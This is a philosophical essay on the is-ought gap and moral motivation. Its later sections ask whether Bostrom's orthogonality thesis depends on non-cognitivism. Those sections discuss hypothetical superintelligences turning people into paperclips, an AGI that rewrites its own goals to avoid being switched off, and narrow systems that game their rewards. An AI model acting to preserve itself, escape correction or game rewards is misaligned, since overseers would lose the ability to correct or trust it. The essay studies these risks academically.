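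In defence of step 2, Hume gives the example of a merchant who adds up what he owes. If the merchant no longer cares what happens to his business, the total won't move him to do anything. Pigden points out that the premise has to be stronger than the claim that every action requires a desire as well as a belief, because a belief might produce the desire. If a woman's belief that a loan would save her from ruin could by itself make her want the loan, then her belief that she ought to repay it might make her want to repay it.

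### Gibbard on deciding what to do

Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, starts from biology. Natural selection produced organisms that keep track of their surroundings, but knowing where a lion is won't help an animal that doesn't avoid it. Creatures like us also have to settle what to do. A biologist could tell the full story of a man who sees someone in need, concludes that he ought to help, and helps. The story would include his conclusion, but not that he was right. Gibbard doesn't think the biologist has overlooked anything, because the man was asking whether to help, and describing him doesn't answer that question.

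On this account, "ought" thoughts are like plans. But thinking that two options are both permissible isn't a plan to take either. Gibbard therefore adds that to believe an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative. A person ought to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to. This gives expressivists a candidate for the attitude that "not wrong" expresses. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard compares himself to a non-naturalist, since neither offers naturalistic definitions, but he thinks he can say more about what normative words mean.

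A cognitivist can admire Gibbard's explanation without accepting it. The review *On Thinking How to Live* (2006) describes him as first constructing an imaginary psychology of planners and then arguing that it is ours. Such planners would face a gap between descriptions and plans, but it doesn't follow that we face one for the same reason.

Gibbard's argument also works better for some "oughts" than for others. He has in mind an all-things-considered "ought" that is "not specifically moral" when he says that asking what he ought to do seems to be the same as asking what to do. On his view, to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. He leaves open whether someone who plans to have these feelings about an act must also plan not to do it. So by his own account, a person might judge an act wrong without having decided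 not to do it.

### Where cognitivists leave the argument

| Cognitivist | What they reject | What they say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Externalists, such as Brink, Svavarsdóttir and Pigden | Step 1 | People usually act on moral beliefs because they want to do what is right |
| Michael Smith | Step 1, unless it allows for irrationality | A person who judges an act right is motivated to do it or else is practically irrational |
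| Anti-Humeans | Step 2 | A belief about what one ought to do can produce a desire by itself |
| Ralph Wedgwood | Steps 2 and 5 | "Ought" gets its meaning from its role in planning, but "ought" judgements are beliefs |
| Those who compare the gap about consciousness | Step 5 | Some gaps have nothing to do with attitudes |

### The amoralist

Internalism fits much of ordinary life. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues observe in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that people who conclude while deliberating that an act is wrong typically stop considering it. They also observe that we tend to doubt someone's sincerity if she calls meat-eating wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it.

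Externalists answer with the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements and doesn't care about them. Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, quotes several examples. David Brink's amoralist recognises moral considerations and "remains unmoved". Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's character Patrick knows what it would be right to do and "could not have cared less". Step 1 is meant to hold necessarily, so it is false if Patrick is even possible.

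Internalists describe such people differently. James Dreier imagines a politician who announces that a life in the service of others is good, but has no inclination to serve anyone and keeps promoting self-reliance. Dreier thinks we would say that the politician is insincere or is misusing the word "good". Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only what other people call wrong.

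Externalists also need to explain why moral judgements motivate most people. Pigden answers that most people want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Health warnings on cigarette packets influence smokers too, but only because smokers don't want to die. Moral beliefs may work the same way, since parents teach children to hate what is wrong as well as to recognise it.

Smith objects that this makes good people look like moral fetishists. A good man saves his wife because she is his wife. If he has to add that husbands ought to save their wives, he has had "one thought too many", a phrase Smith takes from Bernard Williams. Pigden replies that the question was why people in general tend to live by their principles, and that many conscientious people, such as Nazis and Inquisitors, are not good. He also thinks a desire to do right can give rise to concerns that no longer depend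 on it. He joined Amnesty International because he was looking for a good cause, and then came to care about political prisoners for their own sake, which seems to answer Smith's objection.

Some philosophers have looked for amoralists among clinical cases. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, Adina Roskies challenged strong internalism in 2003 by pointing to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Psychopaths are the other usual candidates. Larsen cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 4,376 people, which found no robust evidence that psychopaths are worse at making moral judgements than other people. This undermines the popular idea that they can't tell right from wrong. It doesn't refute internalism, because internalists can say that a psychopath who gives the right answers isn't sincerely judging anything,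 but they then need evidence for this other than his lack of motivation.

Non-cognitivists can concede much of this and still defend their explanation of the gap. Clarke-Doane thinks externalists have misidentified the issue, which is whether knowing a fact ends deliberation, not whether it motivates anyone. He quotes Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". Patrick can admit that helping is morally right and still conclude that, all things considered, he needn't help. This conclusion, unlike his moral belief, seems to settle what he will do.

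So externalists need a case in which someone judges that she ought to do something, all things considered, and isn't moved at all. Severe depression may provide one. A woman may believe without reservation that she ought to get out of bed, and have no inclination to move. Internalists can reply that the connection holds only for people who are rational or psychologically normal. That is plausible, but then step 3 no longer follows. If a judgement motivates people only when they are rational, it could be a belief that rational people respond to, which is how Smith can be both an internalist and a cognitivist. The most easily defended version of internalism is therefore too weak to establish non-cognitivism.

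### What people say about amoralists

Shaun Nichols tested whether ordinary people think amoralists are possible. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, and 85% said that he does.

Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with larger groups, and only about half of the participants agreed. The researchers also criticised the study's design. In the story, John has no emotional reaction to hurting people, but he may still have some motivation to avoid it. Readers may also credit him with understanding because they want to hold him responsible. And internalists make a claim about moral judgement, which is closer to belief than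 to understanding.

They therefore wrote a story about Anna, who has to choose between two identical phones at the same price. One comes with a free $20 donation to help fight starvation in Sudan. Anna classifies choosing the other phone as "morally wrong", but her classifications don't influence her choices. Different participants then answered different questions about her.

| Case | Participants | Question | Said yes |
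|---|---|---|---|
| John (Nichols) | 26 undergraduates | Does he really understand that it is wrong? | 85% |
| John (repeated) | 93 people online | The same | 48% |
| John (repeated) | 40 US college students | The same | 50% |
| Anna | One group | Does she understand that it is wrong? | 76% |
| Anna | Another group | Does she believe that it is wrong? | 46% |
| Anna | Another group | Does she herself think that it is wrong? | 49% |

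The results for Anna are odd, because most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Participants may have taken "understands" to mean that Anna knows what other people call wrong. Björnsson and colleagues tested this explanation by telling participants that Anna always used moral words in that way. If it were right, the difference between understanding and believing should have grown, but it disappeared. Shields thinks the effect is probably real and may reflect a division in how people think about moral judgement.

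Björnsson and colleagues conclude from their whole series of studies that most people have some internalist conception of moral belief, though the figures for Anna alone are much closer to an even split. In an earlier study, *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund found "surprisingly little support" for the best-known forms of internalism. But they too may not have ruled out that the characters had a little motivation, which would make externalist answers more likely. They also asked whether an unmotivated person *could* think an act morally required. Some people may have said no only because they found this unlikely, which would make internalist answers more likely.

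Such studies can show whether philosophers are right to call their own reactions common sense. Björnsson and colleagues hoped in particular to detect bias, since non-cognitivists have a reason to find amoralists incoherent and realists have a reason not to. But the studies can't show what moral judgements are. Even if everyone refused to say that Anna believes anything is wrong, they might do so because they expect, with good reason, that people with moral beliefs usually care about them.

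Psychologists have also studied why people move from "is" to "ought". In *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* (2016), Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian report five studies with 629 children and adults. They argue that people tend to explain common practices by inherent features of the things involved. For instance, people may think that roses are given on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, which makes giving them seem good. This account describes how people reason and doesn't show that the inference is valid. If anything, because people make the inference so readily, moral questions often don't *feel* open until someone raises them. Cognitivists and non-cognitivists can both accept this account, since a mistaken explanation could produce either a belief or an attitude.

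Specialists are divided as well. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives the figures for metaethicists from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Realism: 65.35% | Anti-realism: 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral motivation | Internalism: 41.18% | Externalism: 44.80% | 16.74% |

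The shares for realism and internalism add up to more than 100%, so unless rather different people answered the two questions, some metaethicists accept both. They evidently don't think internalism leads to non-cognitivism, but we can't tell from the survey whether they reject the Humean theory or accept only a weak form of internalism. The survey also measures only opinion, and a majority of specialists can be wrong.

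### Beliefs that guide action

A cognitivist can accept that the gap exists because "ought" guides action. Ralph Wedgwood develops this idea in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). He starts from the idea that some words get their meaning from how we reason with them. To understand "and", a person has to see that "It is cold and wet" follows from "It is cold" and "It is wet" together, and vice versa. But "It is cold and wet" still describes the weather. Similarly, Wedgwood holds that to understand "ought", a person has to see that accepting "I ought to leave" commits her to planning to leave. On his view, the judgement is true if leaving is part of a plan that would be correct for her.

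This explains the gap much as Gibbard does. A person can accept that an act would produce the most happiness without being committed to any plan, so no definition of "ought" in terms of happiness captures its role. But the explanation doesn't imply that "ought" judgements are plans.

Thoughts about oneself are a useful comparison. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he himself was making the mess. No description of the shopper that left out "I" would have led him to check his own trolley. His realisation had a special role in guiding action, but it was plainly a true belief.

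Non-cognitivists can answer that Perry stopped because he didn't want to spill sugar, so his belief moved him only with the help of a desire. Wedgwood needs "ought" beliefs to move rational people without such help, which step 2 rules out. But Hume's defence of step 2 is inconclusive. He divides beliefs into those about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and those about matters of fact, chiefly causes and effects, and argues that neither kind moves us unless we already care about something. The merchant's belief about his debts, for example, moves him only if he does. But a belief that he *ought* to pay them doesn't obviously belong to either kind, and cognitivists deny that it would need a desire to move him, so Hume can't just assume that it would. Pigden, who is unsympathetic to internalism, also thinks that the argument begs the question.

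A better objection concerns what "ought" beliefs are about. Gibbard says that anyone who explains decisions by "ought" beliefs has to explain what "ought" means, and that his own explanation starts with deciding, which we already understand. Wedgwood explains "ought" in terms of *correct* plans, but "correct" looks like another normative word. In *Deliberative Authority and Representational Determinacy*, McPherson argues that a single deep challenge underlies two familiar complaints against realists: that they can't explain why normative thoughts matter in deliberation, and that they can't explain how those thoughts come to be about anything definite.

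Some realists try to answer the second complaint by saying that "ought" refers to whichever suitable property is most fundamental in nature. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods. All the food one community likes happens to contain a certain chemical element, so its word matches a more fundamental property, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste.

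These objections are a problem for Wedgwood's realism, but less so for his account of the gap. Even an error theorist could accept that account while denying that any plan is correct in Wedgwood's sense. His reply seems the best of the three, because he accepts that "ought" is practical and disputes only what follows from that.

### The comparison with consciousness

Other gaps don't seem to involve action. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, what she learns doesn't follow from any physical description by meaning alone. Yet hardly anyone infers that "Mary is seeing red" expresses an attitude. Dualists say there are facts about experience over and above the physical ones, much as Enoch says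 about normative facts. Many physicalists say the facts are the same but Mary acquires a new way of thinking about them.

There are partial exceptions. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that "I am in pain" replaces a cry, and David Lewis held that Mary gains an ability to recognise and imagine red but learns no new fact. But Wittgenstein's suggestion is hard to extend to "She is in pain", which looks like a description.

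The non-cognitivist can reply that the two gaps behave differently. Once Mary sees a tomato, she knows what seeing red is like. No comparable experience settles an ethical question. Two people who have both suffered terribly can still disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient to die. The non-cognitivist can add that the gap about consciousness has no generally accepted explanation, so the comparison doesn't provide one for ethics. She needs to claim only that the ethical gap comes from attitudes, not that every gap does. The comparison therefore shows that a conceptual gap is not by itself a sign of non-cognitivism, but it doesn't show that step 5 is false.

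The comparison with consciousness may also be awkward for Cornell realists, who might hope to borrow the physicalist's answer. According to a well-known objection to physicalism, if we could discover only by investigation that pain is a brain state, we must think of that state in two ways, by its physical features and by how it feels. The feeling then seems to be a further property that the physicalist has left out. Hambly's *The Normative Property Dualism Argument* applies the same reasoning to naturalists who think that inquiry could reveal a normative property to be a natural one, and argues that they will have to say this property has further normative properties of its own. A naturalist would then have to show that those are natural too, and the comparison doesn't help her do that.

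## Whether the orthogonality thesis needs non-cognitivism

Some people think no artificial intelligence could know far more than all human beings combined, including everything about pain, and want nothing except paperclips. They think anything so clever would realise that paperclips aren't worth killing for. Others reply with Hume's law. If no "ought" follows from an "is", such a machine could know all the facts and never conclude that it ought to spare anybody.

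The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, implies that such a machine is possible. The thesis doesn't seem to need Hume's law, let alone non-cognitivism. It matters more whether moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, but even that doesn't settle whether the thesis is true.

### What Bostrom claims

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) presents it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that a possible agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

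Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent in this sense if it is good at getting what it wants, whatever that is. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational agent must also want the right things.

"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would probably not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, excludes such cases and restates the thesis as a claim about what can exist. He argues that anyone who denies it has to believe there is some fairly simple goal that no efficient algorithm could pursue in the real world. A society that spent a million years and vast resources trying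 to build such an algorithm would have to fail. The society would also have to be incapable of pursuing the goal itself, however badly it wanted to, which Armstrong thinks contradicts what we know about human nature.

This makes the denial look extreme, but it doesn't refute a determined moral realist. Armstrong suggests a threat could motivate the society. The realist can reply that people who make paperclips under threat have survival as their final goal, and that intelligent beings could pursue paperclips only as a means. Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral realism because he thinks nobody can currently resolve it by observation.

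The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. As Bostrom notes, it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain) whatever goal they liked. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest thesis and then relying on a stronger one when they argue that AI is dangerous. The stronger thesis, about which goals advanced systems are likely to have, depends heavily on how people build them. Metaethics bears more directly on the modest thesis.

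### Three ways to do without the Humean theory

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs alone can't produce motives. If this is right, it would help him against the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, for example about what is good, which necessarily produce certain motives.

But Bostrom denies that his thesis presupposes the theory. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

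1. An agent might have standing desires so strong that they override any motive its beliefs produce.
2. High intelligence might not bring with it the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
3. It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Overriding desires explain how a machine could go on making paperclips, much as an addict can want to stop but want the drug more. But this doesn't quite save the thesis as stated, because if a belief has given the machine even a faint wish to spare people for their own sake, making paperclips is no longer its only final goal.

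The suggestion about missing beliefs is more promising. *Superintelligence 9*, a commentary on Bostrom's later book, calls it hard to defeat because Bostrom only has to claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee true moral beliefs, which allows that a superintelligence might acquire them. The commentary also says it is hard to imagine an AI with nothing that works like a belief or a desire. This seems right, since anything that plans has to keep track of how things are and rank possible outcomes.

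Bostrom also discusses Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

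Someone with this attitude isn't trying to minimize his lifetime's suffering, so it is a weak objection that he would be very bad at it. A better objection is that he works against himself. On Monday he would pay a dentist to move a painful operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to get out of it. If he noticed this, he might want to change, but only to stop wasting money, and he could do that just as well by ceasing to care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday itself.

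Bostrom goes further and says that his thesis could still hold even if there were objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would comprehend, and nobody could fully comprehend them without being motivated to comply. An agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full rationality or full moral comprehension requires. This shows only that the thesis could hold in that case, and to show that it would, Bostrom needs a reason to think that the missing faculty is separate from skill at prediction and planning.

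### Two questions and five cases

The slogan "no ought from an is" makes it easy to confuse the question of whether the paperclip machine can infer moral truths from the facts it knows with the question of whether accepting a moral truth would move it to act. Hume's law concerns only the first question, while internalists and externalists disagree about the second.

The comparison below applies the distinctions between the gaps to Bostrom's example, though neither he nor his critics make this argument. Suppose that the machine wants only paperclips, knows every natural fact, makes no mistakes in logic and uses moral words as competently as any English speaker. Suppose also that it ought not to turn people into paperclips. The logical version of Hume's law holds in all five cases but makes no difference to any of them, because the machine can know things that logic alone doesn't tell it, such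 as that there is a hedgehog in the garden. "Gap" in the table therefore means the conceptual gap. "Strong internalism" means motivational internalism without any added condition, such as that the person is rational.

| Case | Can it infer that it ought to spare people? | Would this judgement move it? | Can it go on wanting only paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, externalism | Yes, from the facts and the meanings of words | Not necessarily | Yes |
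| No gap, strong internalism | Yes, from the facts and the meanings of words | Yes | Only if it fails to draw the inference |
| Gap, externalism | Not from facts and meanings alone | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Gap, strong internalism | Not from facts and meanings alone | Yes | Only if it doesn't reach the judgement in some other way |
| Non-cognitivism | No, because the judgement is an attitude and not a belief about a fact | Yes, on the usual versions | Yes, if knowing the facts never brings the attitude with it |

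If externalism is true, orthogonality does not require a conceptual gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose an analytic naturalist is right that "ought" means something like *would produce the most happiness*. The machine can then use the meaning of "ought" and facts about human happiness to work out that it ought to spare people. But under externalism, it can reach that conclusion without having any interest in doing what it ought to do, so it can go on wanting only paperclips.

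The gap isn't *sufficient* either. Suppose there is a gap and strong internalism is true. The machine can't get from natural facts to an "ought" through the meanings of words alone, but it may get there another way. Cornell realists think that people learn what is good by inquiry, and the machine is better at inquiry than we are. Some non-naturalists think that we recognise reasons by reflection, somewhat as we recognise mathematical truths, and the machine is good at mathematics too. If it concluded in either way that it ought to spare people, it would want to do so, at least to some extent. Bostrom would then have to rely on his suggestion that intelligence need not bring moral beliefs with it, which the conceptual gap alone doesn't establish.

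Bostrom's thesis is hardest to defend if strong internalism is true and there is no gap between "is" and "ought". The machine could then infer the moral judgement from facts it already knows, and the judgement would necessarily motivate it. It might never draw the inference, since nobody draws every conclusion that follows from what they know, but it would be odd if a superintelligence stayed unmoved only because it had missed this one. However, the combination is hard to believe. If "ought" means *would produce the most happiness*, then believing that an act would produce the most happiness has to motivate everyone who sees the connection. Most people would find that implausible for a purely factual belief, and would sooner give up the definition or strong internalism.

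The orthogonality thesis fits most easily with non-cognitivism, but it neither requires non-cognitivism nor follows from it. If judging that one ought to spare people consists in having a certain attitude or plan, the machine can know everything there is to know without making the judgement. This conclusion assumes, however, that knowing the facts never rationally requires the attitude and never inevitably produces it. Expressivists needed nearly the same assumption to explain Hume's law. A non-cognitivist who thought that every clear thinker must come to disapprove of cruelty could consistently reject the orthogonality thesis. Many cognitivists, on the other hand, can accept that beliefs and motives are independent in this way. Pigden, for example, is an externalist who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs, all of them false.

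### Can externalism do the work alone?

If externalism is true, the machine can go on wanting only paperclips, whether or not there is an is-ought gap. Externalism therefore looks like the assumption Bostrom needs. It does remove the threat that moral judgement poses to the orthogonality thesis, since the machine can make moral judgements without being motivated by them.

But externalism does not imply the orthogonality thesis, for two reasons. First, externalists claim that someone can judge an act right and not care. A single severely depressed person who did so would prove them right, but we would learn little from that case about what is possible for a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal. Second, intelligence might affect goals for reasons that have nothing to do with moral judgement.

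Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip machine that is still weaker than its programmers, who may switch it off. It could promise to care about their welfare, but it knows it would break the promise once it was strong enough, and it expects the programmers to know this too. So it rewrites its own goals to give real weight to what they want, and lets them see the change. It does this because it expects to make more paperclips if it survives, but afterwards it really does care about something other than paperclips.

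Miller and colleagues conclude that if many equally powerful AIs had to bargain and compete for survival, they might all end up with nearly the same goals. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any intelligence can go with nearly any goal in *any* environment, from a weak one, on which each pair is possible in *some* environment. Their scenario counts only against the strong thesis, because a machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to bargain. Views about the meaning of "ought" have no bearing on the scenario, so externalism isn't enough to secure the strong thesis.

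The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with Michael Smith's view that only irrational people fail to be moved by their moral judgements. If Smith is right, the machine that judges that it ought to spare people but doesn't care is practically irrational. Bostrom can accept this, as long as the irrationality doesn't make the machine worse at getting paperclips.

Positive support for the thesis has to come from how agents could work. Armstrong points out that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal that rises when the world is as the goal requires. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent, plans the same way whatever the reward is for. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller one that could exist in our world and would serve its goal. If it could succeed for a given goal,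 then an efficient agent with that goal is possible.

A critic can still ask whether every real agent keeps its goal separate from the rest of its thinking. Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate component that contains the goal. For these he needs other arguments. One is that people already have an enormous range of motives, and if we could build human-level AI at all, we could probably give it any motive that a human being has had. This argument covers many goals, but it may not cover wanting only paperclips, since few people, if any, have wanted that.

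### What would make a superintelligence moral?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, approaches the problem from the other side. He asks what would have to be true for morality to constrain every superintelligence, and he lists these conditions:

1. Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
2. "Moral cognitivism": any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
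3. Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act accordingly.

Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He had already examined moral realism as a challenge to Bostrom's theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018).

Häggström uses "cognitivism" in an unusual sense, for the view that someone can find out the moral truth, rather than the view that moral judgements are beliefs. Mackie was a cognitivist in the usual sense even though he thought there was no moral truth to learn. Dung describes Häggström's condition more clearly as the denial of moral scepticism. Häggström's internalism is also stronger than usual, because he requires the agent to *act* on its moral knowledge, whereas internalists normally claim only that it would have some motivation to do so.

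The conceptual gap is not on the list of conditions. It doesn't matter to Häggström whether the machine learns moral truths from definitions, by inquiry or by reflection, as long as it learns them. A philosopher can reject the Tall Order by rejecting any one of the conditions. An error theorist rejects realism, a sceptic denies that everyone intelligent enough can learn the truth, and an externalist denies that learning it would be enough to motivate them. Non-cognitivists have traditionally denied realism, so their view is only one of several grounds for rejecting the Tall Order.

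Simon Blackburn's expressivism complicates this a little, because his minimalism about truth lets him say that there are moral truths, that people know some of them, and that people who make moral judgements are typically motivated by them. He could still deny that intelligence is enough for moral knowledge. On his view, someone who disapproved of nothing would lack moral knowledge no matter how well she could reason. So an argument that uses the Tall Order has to say more than that moral claims can be true and that we can know them.

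Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks we should give it a nonzero probability. He also admits that it exposes a weakness in an answer he gave to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like *make paperclips until you find something worthier*. He now grants that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the Tall Order would call into question.

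Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not be good for us. If the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom has suggested letting almost all of the accessible universe be used this way and keeping one galaxy for ourselves. But we could make that compromise only if we could choose the machine's values, which we couldn't if the Tall Order were true.

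### Does internalism predict what a machine would do?

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it would protect anyone. Strong internalists don't usually deny that someone could write excellent books on ethics and give good moral advice without being moved by any of it. They only deny that such an amoralist sincerely judges anything wrong.

The same goes for a superintelligence that says "Killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. According to Dung, strong internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which doesn't make it any less dangerous. Similarly, the necessary truth that every bachelor is unmarried tells us whom to call a bachelor, but it doesn't make anyone unmarried.

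If Dung is right, the two internalist cases in the table threaten Bostrom's thesis less than they seem to. The machine might know all the facts, and even write the best ethics papers, without making any judgement that would necessarily motivate it. Philosophers could then say either that it lacked moral beliefs or that it had them and didn't care, but its behaviour would be the same.

This reply works well against internalists like Hare, who treat motivation as part of what makes something a moral judgement. It is weaker against those who reject the Humean theory and think that understanding a moral truth *produces* a desire. They expect that if a machine came to understand that suffering matters, this would change what it wants. Dung can't object that they are only telling us how to use the word "judgement", though he can ask why a system that is good at ethics papers should have this kind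 of understanding.

Dung's argument shows that Häggström's conditions compete with each other. The more motivation we require before we count something as moral knowledge, the less reason we have to think that intelligence alone would provide it. If we require only correct answers, intelligence may well provide them, but it is doubtful that they would motivate anyone. The argument does not show that the conditions are consistent with a superintelligent paperclip machine. If any sufficiently intelligent agent can and does gain moral knowledge, and this knowledge compels it to act, then the machine will behave morally.

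Dung also points to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. Researchers have trained systems to do this very well for many different rewards, including silly ones. In cases from 2016 to 2022, some systems collected rewards in ways nobody intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely in a video game. Their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible goal. These were narrow systems, however, and Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also result from training with nearly any reward.

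### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way others use Bostrom's thesis. They set out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

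Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The first is about *general* intelligence, the kind humans have and a superintelligence would have more of, and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it always means general intelligence, they think the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do this better.

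To show how arbitrary the alternative is, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Defenders of the standard argument expect this system to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and to plan a bank robbery so that it can bribe its opponent. They apparently don't expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think beyond the game to robbing a bank wouldn't also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

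Häggström answers that the system can consider all these thoughts but won't accept the false ones. Nobody expects a superintelligence to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, or thinks it stupid for not doing so. He then argues that for an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means *leads to more wins*, so it is false, for this agent, that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins is the same. This assumes that the word's meaning depends on what the agent cares about. But English speakers don't use "better" to mean *better for winning at Go*, and the system could surely understand what they do mean. Häggström recognises that his reading may look like an unjustified assumption of subjectivism, so he goes on to discuss moral realism.

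Dung replies more simply that the orthogonality thesis claims only that intelligence and *final goals* are independent, not that intelligence and *moral reasoning* are. The system can reflect on its goal, conclude that the goal is worthless by human standards or even by objective ones, and have no motive to change it. Changing it would usually be a mistake by the standard of its present goal, since the system would win fewer games.

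People revise their goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine might not. He suggests that our truly final goals may be closer to basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This isn't entirely convincing, because people have starved themselves for a cause. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's final goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning, even if ours aren't fixed that way. That is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible.

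Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They say that this would need a separate defence, and that anyone who assumed it could discard the orthogonality thesis. It does need a defence, and externalists have tried to supply one. But it is odd to treat this assumption as a replacement for the thesis, since a machine that sees what is right and still wants paperclips is just the sort of agent that Bostrom thinks is possible.

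### Learning about people and learning to be good

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically, so that removing one would damage the other. Railton therefore questions the idea that we could build a complete intelligence first and add ethics afterwards, which would presumably mean we could also take the ethics away.

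Railton's evidence comes mainly from human development. Infants learn about people and objects together, because nothing around them matters more to them than the people who look after them. They soon have to represent what others want and believe, as well as what they want themselves. By the age of three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Psychopaths show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing what will go badly for themselves. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he thinks they depend on communities that others have built. No known human community consists mainly of people who take whatever advantage they can, and the communities that learn most are those that cooperate. Similarly, a group of self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn faster than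 a group that did not share data.

This makes it more likely that an AI that learned as children do would pick up some sensitivity to ethics. It counts less against Bostrom, because Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. An AI could also represent what others want without giving it any weight, just as a confidence trickster has to know what his victims hope for but doesn't care whether they get it. Cooperation is an advantage only if there are others to cooperate with, and a thousand copies of one paperclip machine could pool all their data without caring about anyone else.

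People who think that a machine would learn morality in order to predict us make a similar mistake. To predict how humans will react to being turned into paperclips, a machine must know what humans believe is wrong, but it doesn't have to share those beliefs. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse without coming to believe that those foods are forbidden.

Some moral realists make a bolder argument. A superintelligence would know calculus and would know that no bachelor can be married, though we learn neither by observing nature. They see no reason why it wouldn't also work out that suffering is bad, and that suffering on a Tuesday is as bad as the same suffering on any other day. If it is fully rational, they think, it will pursue what it sees to be worth pursuing. On this view, we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser only in the way we can imagine a brilliant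 biologist who rejects evolution.

Other realists reply that there are two kinds of rationality. One is weighing evidence and keeping one's views consistent, and the other is responding to the reasons there really are. Parfit's man can be rational in the first way and not the second, because his indifference to future Tuesdays is crazy but involves no contradiction. False moral views in general don't seem incoherent. A machine that started with bizarre views about what matters and made them more and more consistent might therefore end up with views that were perfectly consistent and still bizarre.

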